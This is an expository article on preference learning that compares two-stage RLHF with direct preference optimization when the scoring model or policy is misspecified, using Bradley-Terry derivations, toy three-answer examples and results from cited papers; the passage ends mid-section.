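# Two-Stage and Direct Preference Fitting When the Learned Scorer Is Misspecified

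## What are the two ways of learning from pairwise judgements?

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning in which a model learns from comparisons instead of ratings. A judge picks the better of two outputs. An algorithm infers what the judge values from many such choices, and developers then adjust a system to match those values. They use preference learning, for example, to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

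There are two main ways to train a system on pairwise judgements. In two-stage fitting, developers fit a scoring model, a function that gives every output one number for quality, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In direct fitting, they adjust the system without a scoring model until its own probabilities account for the judge's choices. The standard example is direct preference optimization (DPO). Under ideal conditions the two methods can produce the same system, but real models can't represent everything, and those limits affect the two methods differently.

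### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. One person asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

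That is one pairwise judgement, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred response $y_l$. It doesn't record how much better the preferred response was, or whether the person liked it for the correct name or for the careful caveat.

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking people for something like a mark out of ten instead of a comparison, but people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Statisticians had met the same problem long before in food tasting, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends comparisons for experiments where "no natural measuring scale is available".

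Getting from choices back to numbers takes an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already proposed in 1929 for chess. Each item has a positive worth, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two worths added together. If one writes the worth of a response as $e^{r^*}$, the chance that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

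$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Here $r^*$ is the true quality, the measure that the judgements should reflect. Two responses of equal quality win half the time each. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. So the judge sometimes picks the worse response, and does so more often when the two are close.

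The formula depends only on the difference in quality between the two responses, so adding 100 to the quality of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how good the responses are relative to one another, but not whether they were all good or all bad.

To fit a scoring model $r$, one looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. That means maximising the log-likelihood

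$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, the pair contributes about $-0.13$ to the sum. If it scores that response 2 points lower, the pair contributes about $-2.13$. Confident mistakes lower the sum most, so they have the most influence on the fit. The training data show which response was preferred but contain no correct scores. In practice, developers build the model by replacing the last layer of a language model, which outputs next-word probabilities, with a layer that outputs a single number.

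### Optimising against the score

The second stage trains the thing that acts. For a language model this is the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of each response to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that developers have already tuned on good example answers, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

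The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift by averaging, over responses drawn from the new policy, the logarithm of how many times more probable each one has become. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ is the increase in average score needed to offset one more unit of divergence, so a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting point.

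Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the output. It also stops the policy from producing text so unlike the judged examples that the scoring model is no longer valid. In their style tasks, where judges rated only style, the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

A toy version of the South African question shows the trade-off between score and penalty. Suppose only two answers exist, "Zuma" with a score of 0 and "Ramaphosa" with a score of 2. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 1. Leaving the policy alone gives an average score of 0.80 with no penalty. Always answering "Ramaphosa" gives a score of 2 and a penalty of 0.92, which leaves 1.08. The best policy answers "Ramaphosa" 83% of the time and has an average score of 1.27 after the penalty.

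With only two answers, you can find that optimum by hand. With a real language model, developers use reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the scoring model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. This works, but the policy has to keep generating text throughout training, and many settings need careful tuning.

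### How DPO removes the scoring model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the second stage has an exact solution in theory, and uses this solution to rewrite the first stage. The derivation takes four steps.

**Solve the second stage.** Fix a prompt and any score $r$. The objective is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

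$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \;=\; \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x)$ and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence from $\pi$ to the rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

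$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the toy example, "Zuma" gets weight $0.6 \times e^0 = 0.6$ and "Ramaphosa" gets $0.4 \times e^2 \approx 2.96$. The weights sum to 3.56, so the probability of "Ramaphosa" is 2.96 out of 3.56, which is the 83% from before. At $\beta = 4$ it would rise only to 52%, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it would reach 97%.

This formula is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, in which the reference policy is the prior belief, the exponentiated score is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated belief. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same identity for whole sequences of states and includes $\beta$ explicitly.

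**Turn it round.** Take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

We can now write any score in terms of the policy that is best for it. But the expression includes $Z(x)$, which is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words) and, in their style tasks, continuations of 24 tokens. The sum for one prompt would have more than $10^{112}$ terms.

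The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for both, cancels. In the toy example, the log ratios are 0.73 for "Ramaphosa" and $-1.27$ for "Zuma". These are not the original scores, but they differ by 2, as the original scores do.

**Substitute.** Put that difference into the log-likelihood for the scoring model, and replace the ideal policy with the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Where the scoring model's output stood, there is now

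$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the implicit score of the policy. DPO minimises the loss

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big),$$

which is the first-stage log-likelihood with its sign reversed and the implicit score in place of the scoring model's. A response has a high implicit score if training has made it much more probable than it was. At the start, when the policy equals the reference policy, every implicit score is zero. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and pairs that the implicit score currently ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important in practice, since a cruder method without it could wreck the model: one summary in their appendix consists of the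 word "girl" followed by "when" over and over.

So DPO needs no second network and no text generation during training. It is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of judgements.

### What the derivation assumes about the policy

The first of the four steps minimised over all policies, that is, every way of spreading probability over responses. Rafailov and colleagues state this in their appendix, where they give the derivation for "a general non-parametric policy class". Under that assumption, the change of variables loses no generality. They prove that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, every score function is the implicit score of some policy, up to a shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Comparisons can't detect such a shift.

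Real language models don't meet the assumption. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) starts from this observation. A model with a finite set of parameters can represent only a small subset of the possible policies, so only a small subset of the possible scores can be its implicit scores. For example, the model used by Ziegler and colleagues had 774 million parameters, while a single prompt had more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations. Nobody needs a model to represent arbitrary probabilities over gibberish, and the scores it can represent may include one close to the desired function, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this.

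A model class is the set of functions that a model can represent as its parameters vary. A model is misspecified when its class doesn't contain the function it is supposed to learn. For example, a scoring model that can respond only to the length of an answer would rank the two South African answers correctly, because the right one happens to be longer. But more judgements could not make it respond to the president's name.

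Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the standard result that, under mild conditions, the maximum-likelihood fit of a misspecified model converges to the member of the model class closest to the truth in KL divergence as the data grow without limit. More data removes the sampling noise but not the gap between that closest member and the truth. Closeness is averaged over the data, so for pairwise judgements it depends on the pair distribution, which is how often each kind of pair is compared. If the model is correctly specified, the fit doesn't depend on the pair distribution in the limit, provided the comparisons connect all the responses in question.

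For DPO, the relevant class is the set of implicit scores that the policy can express. If true quality lies outside this class, the loss still has a minimum and training still moves toward it, but that minimum is no longer guaranteed to solve the second-stage problem. Two-stage fitting with the same limited policy searches the class for the policy that does best by the fitted score, while DPO searches for the policy whose implicit score best predicts the judge's choices. These are the same policy if the class is unlimited, but they may differ if it is limited.

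Comparing the outcomes requires a common yardstick. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use the second-stage objective with true quality in place of the fitted score:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Their reason is fairness, since both methods are designed to reach this goal. The choice is reasonable, but the policy with the higher value doesn't always give better answers. If the toy scores are the true ones, always saying "Ramaphosa" has a true quality of 2 and the 83% policy has 1.66, yet the 83% policy has the higher value because it strays less.

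### Three different things that can go wrong

If the scoring model is too weak, two-stage fitting optimises the policy against a distorted measure of quality, however capable the policy is. Developers sometimes choose a small scoring model to save computing power. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, which paired a scoring model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. A small scoring model isn't necessarily too weak, because scoring an answer may take a simpler function than writing one. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues deliberately weakened the scoring model by training only the last block and output layer of a small language model.

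The policy class may instead be too weak, so that no policy in it behaves as the ideal formula requires, even if a perfect scoring model is available. Shi and colleagues imitated this by freezing the first half of the policy's layers. This limitation affects both methods, since both must end with a policy from the class, but it affects DPO in a second way because DPO also uses the policy as its scoring model.

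The judgements may also follow no single score, in which case a larger model of either kind doesn't help. Bradley gives an example in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. The first taster chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled counts are 8, 12 and 10, so a single score fitted to both tasters produces a ranking that matches neither taster's and puts the second taster's favourite last. Even one judge's preferences may fit no single score. If the judge consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can satisfy all three preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) concede that the Bradley-Terry model isn't a reasonable assumption when data come from many raters, as they must at scale, but they still use it for most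 of their analysis. Most of the theory in this area also assumes it.

### Learned graders

The same choice of method arises outside training. In a safety evaluation, testers put a model through many situations, such as requests for help with something dangerous, and someone has to judge the transcripts. There are usually too many for people to read, so testers use a learned grader, a model trained or prompted to score or judge transcripts in a person's place. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a grader to compare summaries. In one comparison it agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%), but with a simpler prompt it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

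Developers who want a safety grader can collect judgements of which of two transcripts is safer. They can then fit a score and derive verdicts from it, or fit the verdict directly. Either model may be unable to represent what the judges meant by "safer". Shi and colleagues ran experiments close to this case, using judgements of which response was safer and treating a learned harmlessness scorer as the truth. But they trained and compared policies that write responses, so applying their results to graders is an inference.

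## Does direct fitting win when only the scoring model is too weak?

In theory, DPO does at least as well as two-stage fitting, and usually better, when the policy can represent the ideal behaviour but the scoring model can't represent true quality. Direct fitting doesn't depend on a scoring model, so a weak one doesn't affect it. But the result requires a very capable policy, and developers who have one can often fix the problem by choosing a better scoring model.

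### Where the two methods agree

The ideal policy, $\pi^*$, is the one that maximises $V$ over all policies. Shi and colleagues start with the easy case, in which the scoring class contains $r^*$, the policy class contains $\pi^*$, judgements are unlimited and the optimisation is perfect. Both methods then do as well as the ideal policy (their Proposition 1).

With unlimited judgements, the log-likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of every choice equals the true one. In two-stage fitting, the scoring model therefore recovers $r^*$, apart from a shift for each prompt that doesn't affect choices, and the second stage maximises $V$ itself. In DPO, the implicit score of $\pi^*$ equals $r^*$ apart from such a shift, so $\pi^*$ also predicts every choice with the right probability, and no policy can have a lower loss.

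*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this baseline holds only if the ideal policy gives the preferred response in every pair the higher probability, which can fail when the reference policy is bad enough. Suppose that in the South African president example, the quality gap is still 2 and $\beta = 1$, but the reference policy answers "Ramaphosa" only 1% of the time. The ideal policy then answers "Ramaphosa" only 7% of the time, because the penalty stops it from moving further from the reference policy. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases RLHF stops at this compromise, while DPO optimizes a different objective, widening the gap between the two responses relative to the reference policy.

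Their argument seems to treat the winner of each pair as fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks "Zuma" 12% of the time, and those judgements limit the gap between the implicit scores. The DPO loss is lowest when the scores differ by exactly 2, which again gives "Ramaphosa" 7%. The two methods still agree, though on a policy that mostly gives the worse answer. Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee a policy that favours the better response, and they accept that RLHF can have the same outcome. Their worry also applies to some extent to real datasets with only one judgement per pair. The winner is then fixed, and a flexible enough model can keep widening the gap without limit. But a scoring model that maximises the same likelihood has the same problem.

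The methods can also agree when both are wrong. Suppose the scoring model can express exactly the same set of scores as the policy's implicit score, and true quality isn't among them. Proposition 6 of Shi and colleagues is that the two final policies are still identical. Both methods maximise the same log-likelihood over the same set of functions, so the fitted score $\hat r$ equals the implicit score of the DPO policy. Put that score into the second-stage objective:

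$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{DPO}}).$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_{\text{DPO}}$, so the second stage returns the same policy as DPO. For example, if both models can respond only to the length of an answer, both learn the same rule about length.

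Swamy and colleagues proved a version of this earlier. Their Theorem 2.2 holds for datasets of any size or coverage. The proof relies on the fact that relabelling the functions in a class doesn't change which of them fits best. The theorem assumes exact optimisation and matching classes, and it leaves out the reference policy by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output.

Theorem 2.3 brings back the reference policy but also assumes that the policy class contains the policies that fit the data best among all possible policies, both with and without a reference policy. Swamy and colleagues need this assumption because they build their matching class from the policy's log probabilities, while DPO scores responses by log ratios to the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's log probabilities can produce a function outside that class. Shi and colleagues build the class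 from log ratios, so they don't need the assumption.

Developers often build the scoring model and the policy from the same language model, as Swamy and colleagues note. But the scoring model reads the whole answer and outputs one number, while the implicit score adds up a contribution from each word as the policy writes it. The two designs may therefore express different classes of functions, even when they share nearly all their parameters.

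### Why a detour through a score can only lose information

If the two methods perform equally well under these conditions, it isn't obvious why anyone would use two-stage fitting, which takes an extra step. Swamy and colleagues sharpen the puzzle with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, a result derived only from a summary of some data can't contain more information about the source than the summary did.

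In two-stage fitting, the fitted score is the only summary of the judgements that the second stage uses, so whatever the scoring model failed to capture is lost. The policy generates a lot of new text during the second stage, but the scoring model labels that text instead of the judge, so the labels add no new evidence about what the judge values.

This limit on information doesn't necessarily lead to worse answers. A summary that drops only irrelevant detail does no harm, and DPO also compresses the judgements, into the parameters of a policy. The argument matters when the scoring class is too small to preserve information the policy needs.

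### What a weak scoring model converges to

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, the econometrician Halbert White (1982) gave the standard account of what happens when a model class doesn't contain the right function. He asked whether the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges and whether its limit means anything. He credits the statisticians Berk and Huber with independently raising the first question, and Huber had already found general conditions under which the estimate converges even when the model is wrong. White brought the meaning of the limit, the estimate's sampling error and tests for misspecification into one framework.

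Stanford's lecture notes give a short derivation of the limit. Let $g$ be the true distribution of the data and $f_\theta$ the model's distribution with parameters $\theta$. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under $g$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(X)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f_\theta).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\theta$, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the divergence.

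For pairwise judgements, the true distribution consists of the judge's choice probabilities. Write $p^*(y,y')$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu(y,y')$ for the share of comparisons between those two responses. With unlimited data, the scoring model settles on the $r$ in its class that minimises

$$\sum_{y,y'} \mu(y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(p^*(y,y') \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\Big),$$

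where the KL divergence is between the true and the predicted probabilities for a single choice. If no score in the class can make every term zero, the scoring model has to trade one pair's error against another's, and the weights $\mu$ set the terms of the trade. More judgements with the same mix of pairs don't change the weights, so the limit stays where it was.

More data can even create false confidence, because the estimate varies less and less around that limit. White showed that the usual statistical tests are invalid for a misspecified model. The lecture notes give a corrected formula for the standard error, the sandwich estimator, which makes the error bar the right width but leaves it centred on the wrong value. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph on the subject, notes that some forms of misspecification prevent the estimate from converging even to the best approximation.

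Direct fitting is subject to the same problem. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as the same kind of projection, from true quality onto the scores that the policy can express. DPO avoids the problem only if the policy can express true quality.

### When the policy is good enough and the scoring model isn't

Proposition 5 of Shi and colleagues covers the case where the scoring class lacks $r^*$ but the policy class contains $\pi^*$. The DPO policy then reaches the highest value $V$ of any policy in the class. The two-stage policy can at best match that value, and in some cases it falls short.

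Most of this follows at once from the assumptions. Since the policy class contains $\pi^*$, DPO finds it by the argument behind Proposition 1. By definition, nothing beats $\pi^*$ on $V$. How much two-stage fitting loses follows from the formula for the best policy:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

If the policy class is unrestricted, the second stage returns the optimal policy for the fitted score. That policy differs from $\pi^*$ whenever the fitted score differs from $r^*$ by something other than a constant for each prompt, and the loss is then positive, though it may be tiny.

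To prove that the loss can occur, Shi and colleagues construct an example with three responses, which can be pictured as a short, a medium-length and a long answer. The short and long answers are correct and equally good. The medium one contains an error and has a true quality of 0. The scoring model can only score answers as a linear function of length, so the medium answer's score is always halfway between the other two. The reference policy produces all three answers equally often, and judges compare every pair equally often.

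The long and short answers both tend to beat the medium one, so the comparisons push the scorer to reward both length and brevity. These effects cancel exactly, so the best fit gives every answer the same score and the second stage leaves the reference policy unchanged. This holds however bad the medium answer is and however low the developers set $\beta$. If the good answers have a quality of 2 and $\beta = 1$, the unchanged policy has an expected quality of 1.33. DPO with an unrestricted policy gives the medium answer only 6% of the time and reaches 1.87.

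### How two-stage fitting can do worse than no training

In that example, the weak scoring model only wastes the training. With slightly different qualities, it can do damage. The three answers and the scoring model stay the same, but the true quality is now 1 for the long answer (perhaps it is correct but rambles), 2 for the short one and 0 for the medium one. The scoring model gives them the scores $w$, $-w$ and $0$, where $w$ is its only adjustable number. The reference policy is still uniform, with an expected quality of 1.00, and $\beta$ is 1.

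No value of $w$ produces the right ranking. If $w$ is positive, the long answer ranks first and the short one, which is the best, ranks last. If $w$ is negative, the short answer ranks first, but the medium one wrongly ranks above the long one.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the long and the medium answer. The long answer wins 73% of them, and the scoring model reproduces this with $w = 1$. The model gives longer answers higher scores, so it ranks the short answer last, even though that answer hardly ever appears in the data. The second stage then produces a policy that gives the long answer 67% of the time, the medium one 24% and the short one 9%. The policy's expected quality is 0.85, which is lower than before training.

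An unrestricted direct fit gives the short answer 67% of the time, the long one 24% and the medium one 9%, for an expected quality of 1.58. The two-stage policy assigns the same three percentages in a different order. Both policies have a KL divergence of 0.27 from the reference policy, but the two-stage policy has moved in the wrong direction.

The table shows how the two-stage result depends on the mix of comparisons, given unlimited data. The remaining comparisons are split equally between the other two pairs.

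| Comparisons between long and medium | Fitted $w$ | Probability of the short answer | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 1.00 | 9% | 0.85 |
| 98% | 0.91 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 24% | 0.91 |
| One third | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |

Two-stage fitting does worse than no training whenever $w$ is positive, which happens here once comparisons between the long and medium answers make up more than about 65% of the total. The direct fit has an expected quality of 1.58 for any mix that includes every pair. Subtracting the KL penalty doesn't change the ranking. The value $V$ is 1.31 for the direct fit, 1.11 for two-stage fitting with equal counts, 1.00 for the reference policy and 0.62 for two-stage fitting with the 98% mix.

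A developer could easily miss this failure with the usual checks. With the 98% mix, the scoring model predicts that the long answer beats the medium one 71% of the time, close to the true rate of 73%. But it gives the long answer an 86% chance of beating the short one, when the true rate is 27%. That pair makes up only 1% of the data, so average accuracy on new comparisons from the same source would still look excellent. Checking the predictions separately for each kind of pair would reveal the error, given enough comparisons of the rare kinds.

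More judgements would not help either. If all comparisons are between the long and the medium answer, the standard error of $w$ falls from about 0.23 after 100 judgements to about 0.02 after 10,000. The developer becomes nearly certain that $w$ is 1, but the policy stays at 0.85.

The direct fit also depends on which pairs are compared. If the short answer is never compared with another, the DPO loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the long and medium answers. Policies with an expected quality anywhere from 0.73 to 2 then fit the data equally well, and which one results depends on the details of training. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter and training starts from the reference policy, gradient descent gives an expected quality of about 1.12. This is better than 0.85, but only because the direct fit has no rule about length to extend to the short answer. A policy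 built on a language model would also generalise, possibly badly.

Part of the two-stage loss comes from the scoring class and part from the choice that maximum likelihood makes within it. Shi and colleagues point out that the likelihood does not depend on how the score will be used. In the example, the best policy this scoring model can produce comes from setting $w$ to about −1. Its $V$ is 1.15, which is 0.16 below that of the ideal policy. Maximum likelihood adds only about 0.05 to that loss with equal counts, but 0.54 with the 98% mix, where most of the loss comes from the lopsided comparisons. Developers who have to use a weak scoring model could therefore recover much of the loss by changing which pairs they ask people to judge.

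### An earlier bound, and how much it proves

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. They measured the decision loss, which is the true quality lost by using the fitted policy instead of the best one, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They assumed that scores are weighted sums of features of the response, and that the logarithm of a policy's probabilities is also such a sum, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. No such score matches true quality exactly, but at least one is within $\varepsilon$ of it for every response.

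Under these assumptions they bounded the decision loss of each method. Both bounds have a term for the cost of the KL penalty and a term for sampling error. Two-stage fitting then has an extra $2\varepsilon$, which no amount of data removes. The extra term for DPO is the smaller of $2\varepsilon$ and a quantity proportional to

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*} \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best policy in the class. Developers choose $\beta$, so Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can shrink its extra error and two-stage fitting can't.

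The $2\varepsilon$ comes from a standard argument. If two scores never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then any policy's average scores under the two also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy with the highest average approximate score may be overrated by up to $\varepsilon$, and the truly best policy may be underrated by up to $\varepsilon$, so their true quality differs by at most $2\varepsilon$.

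That reasoning needs the fitted score itself to be within $\varepsilon$ of true quality. Having some score in the class that close isn't enough, because maximum likelihood picks the score that best predicts the comparisons, which may be a different one. In the length example, suppose the long answer has a quality of 0.2, the short one 3 and the medium one 0. The closest score that is linear in length is within 0.8 of the truth for all three answers, so $2\varepsilon$ is 1.6. But with the 98% mix of comparisons, the fitted $w$ is still positive, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only the long answer and loses 2.8. It is safer to treat $2\varepsilon$ as the loss from a limited scoring class than as an upper bound on the loss from a badly fitted scoring model.

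The DPO side of the comparison has weaknesses too. At the start of this analysis, Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the ideal policy. Taken literally, this makes the divergence in their extra term zero, so DPO has no extra error, which agrees with Proposition 5. The term matters only if the class slightly misses the ideal policy, and then a smaller $\beta$ may not shrink it. As $\beta$ falls, the ideal policy concentrates on the best response, and a policy that can't concentrate as much gets further from it. In the original length example, take a policy that gives the short answer 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\beta$ times the divergence approaches 0.15, which is the quality that this policy gives up. Nika and colleagues state that they assume the divergence stays bounded, but much of the result depends on that assumption.

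A small $\beta$ also increases the sampling error in the DPO bound, which is proportional to $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_P$ is the number of policy features and $n$ the number of comparisons. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, that ratio is 0.01 at $\beta = 1$ and 1 at $\beta = 0.01$. Nika and colleagues measure quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at $\beta = 0.01$. They recommend lowering $\beta$ only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the data grow.

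Both results are upper bounds on how badly each method can do, so the method with the looser bound may still do better in practice. Shi and colleagues make a stronger argument for direct fitting. They compare the policies themselves and don't need linear scores, though they count the KL penalty as part of the outcome and assume unlimited data.

### How often only the scoring model is too weak

Proposition 5 makes the demanding assumption that the policy class contains the ideal policy. The ideal policy's implicit score, which can be computed from its probabilities, equals true quality up to a shift. A network that can represent the ideal policy can therefore also represent a perfect scoring function, and developers could use its implicit score as their scoring model. The scoring class would then contain $r^*$, and by Proposition 1 the two methods would tie. So direct fitting wins in this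 case because the developers chose a weaker scoring model than they could have had.

Developers sometimes use a scoring model far smaller than the policy, as with InstructGPT. One reason is to save compute, since the second stage runs the scoring model on a great many generated responses. Shi and colleagues add that too few judgements can leave a scoring model poor even if its model class is large enough, but DPO would then have to learn from the same few judgements.

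A scoring model's small size is weak evidence that it is misspecified. Swamy and colleagues tested Pythia scoring models of different sizes on a summarisation task. For each text, a policy wrote several summaries, the scoring model picked one, and GPT-4o judged the quality of the chosen summaries. Scoring models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as ones of the same size, and much larger ones brought no clear improvement. If the small models had been unable to represent what makes a good summary, the larger ones should have done better. The experiment covers only one task and one way of using the score, and picking the best of several summaries is a less demanding test of a scoring model than training a policy against it.

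There is also a general reason to expect the policy to be weaker than the scoring model. A scoring model only has to assess finished answers, while a policy writes word by word and, to follow the ideal formula, must consider at every word how good the possible endings are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a scoring model of the same size. If so, the scoring model is the only weak part mainly when developers have made it much smaller than the policy or barely trained it.

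Some results fit the prediction. In Shi and colleagues' controlled experiments, an online version of DPO beat RLHF when they weakened only the scoring model. They suggest that the proposition also explains why DPO did better than PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO paper. Shi and colleagues note that the scoring model in that comparison started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data. This explanation is plausible, but short training is different from a model class that lacks the right function, and nobody knows whether the policy class contained the ideal policy. Shi and colleagues also list the result as a possible case of both models being too weak.

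## What happens when the decision rule is too weak, or both models are?

If the scoring model can represent true quality but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, two-stage fitting does at least as well as DPO and sometimes much better. DPO can leave the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If both models are too weak, either method can outperform the other.

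### A weak policy is also a weak scoring model

Because DPO scores responses with the policy itself, a weak policy causes the same problem as a weak scoring model. Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues shows that, with unlimited judgements, DPO minimises the same sum of KL divergences, weighted by the pair distribution, as fitting a scoring model does, but it searches only the implicit scores that the policy can express. In their geometric description, the possible scores form a space with one dimension for each combination of prompt and response. The policy's implicit scores form a curved surface inside it, with at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. True quality is a point that usually lies off the surface, and changing the mix of comparisons changes which point on the surface counts as nearest to it.

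Their example has three responses with true qualities of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable number $t$:

$$\pi_t = \frac{(e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1)}{e^{t} + e^{-t} + 1}.$$

The reference policy has $t = 0$ and gives all three answers equally often. These can be the long, short and medium answers from the weak-scorer example, with the same qualities, but now the policy, rather than the scoring model, can respond only to length. Raising $t$ makes the long answer more probable and the short one less probable. The implicit scores are $\beta t$, $-\beta t$ and 0, up to a constant shared by all three.

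Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the long and the medium answer. The long answer wins 73% of them, and DPO reproduces this by setting $\beta t = 1$. At $\beta = 10$ that means $t = 0.1$. The probability of the long answer, which is second best, rises from 33% to 37%, the probability of the short answer, which is best, falls to 30%, and expected quality falls from 1.00 to about 0.97. At $\beta = 1$ the same comparisons give $t = 1$ and a quality of 0.85, matching the result of two-stage fitting with the weak scoring model.

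DPO fails in this example even though data is unlimited, the optimisation is exact and the reference policy covers every answer. Individual choices are random, but with unlimited judgements their frequencies are exact, so there is no sampling noise. The reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Gopalan and colleagues make this point about coverage against Song and colleagues, who had argued in 2024 that DPO needs a reference policy with good coverage of the possible responses.

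Collecting equal numbers of each comparison helps here, giving $t = -0.43$ and a quality of 1.17 at $\beta = 1$. But equal numbers don't always help. Suppose the answers are the same but the reference policy has $t = 2$, so it gives the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. Its expected quality is 0.90. DPO with equal counts moves it to $t = 1.57$ and lowers the quality to 0.87. Developers would need to know the true qualities to choose a safe mix, in which case they wouldn't need the judgements.

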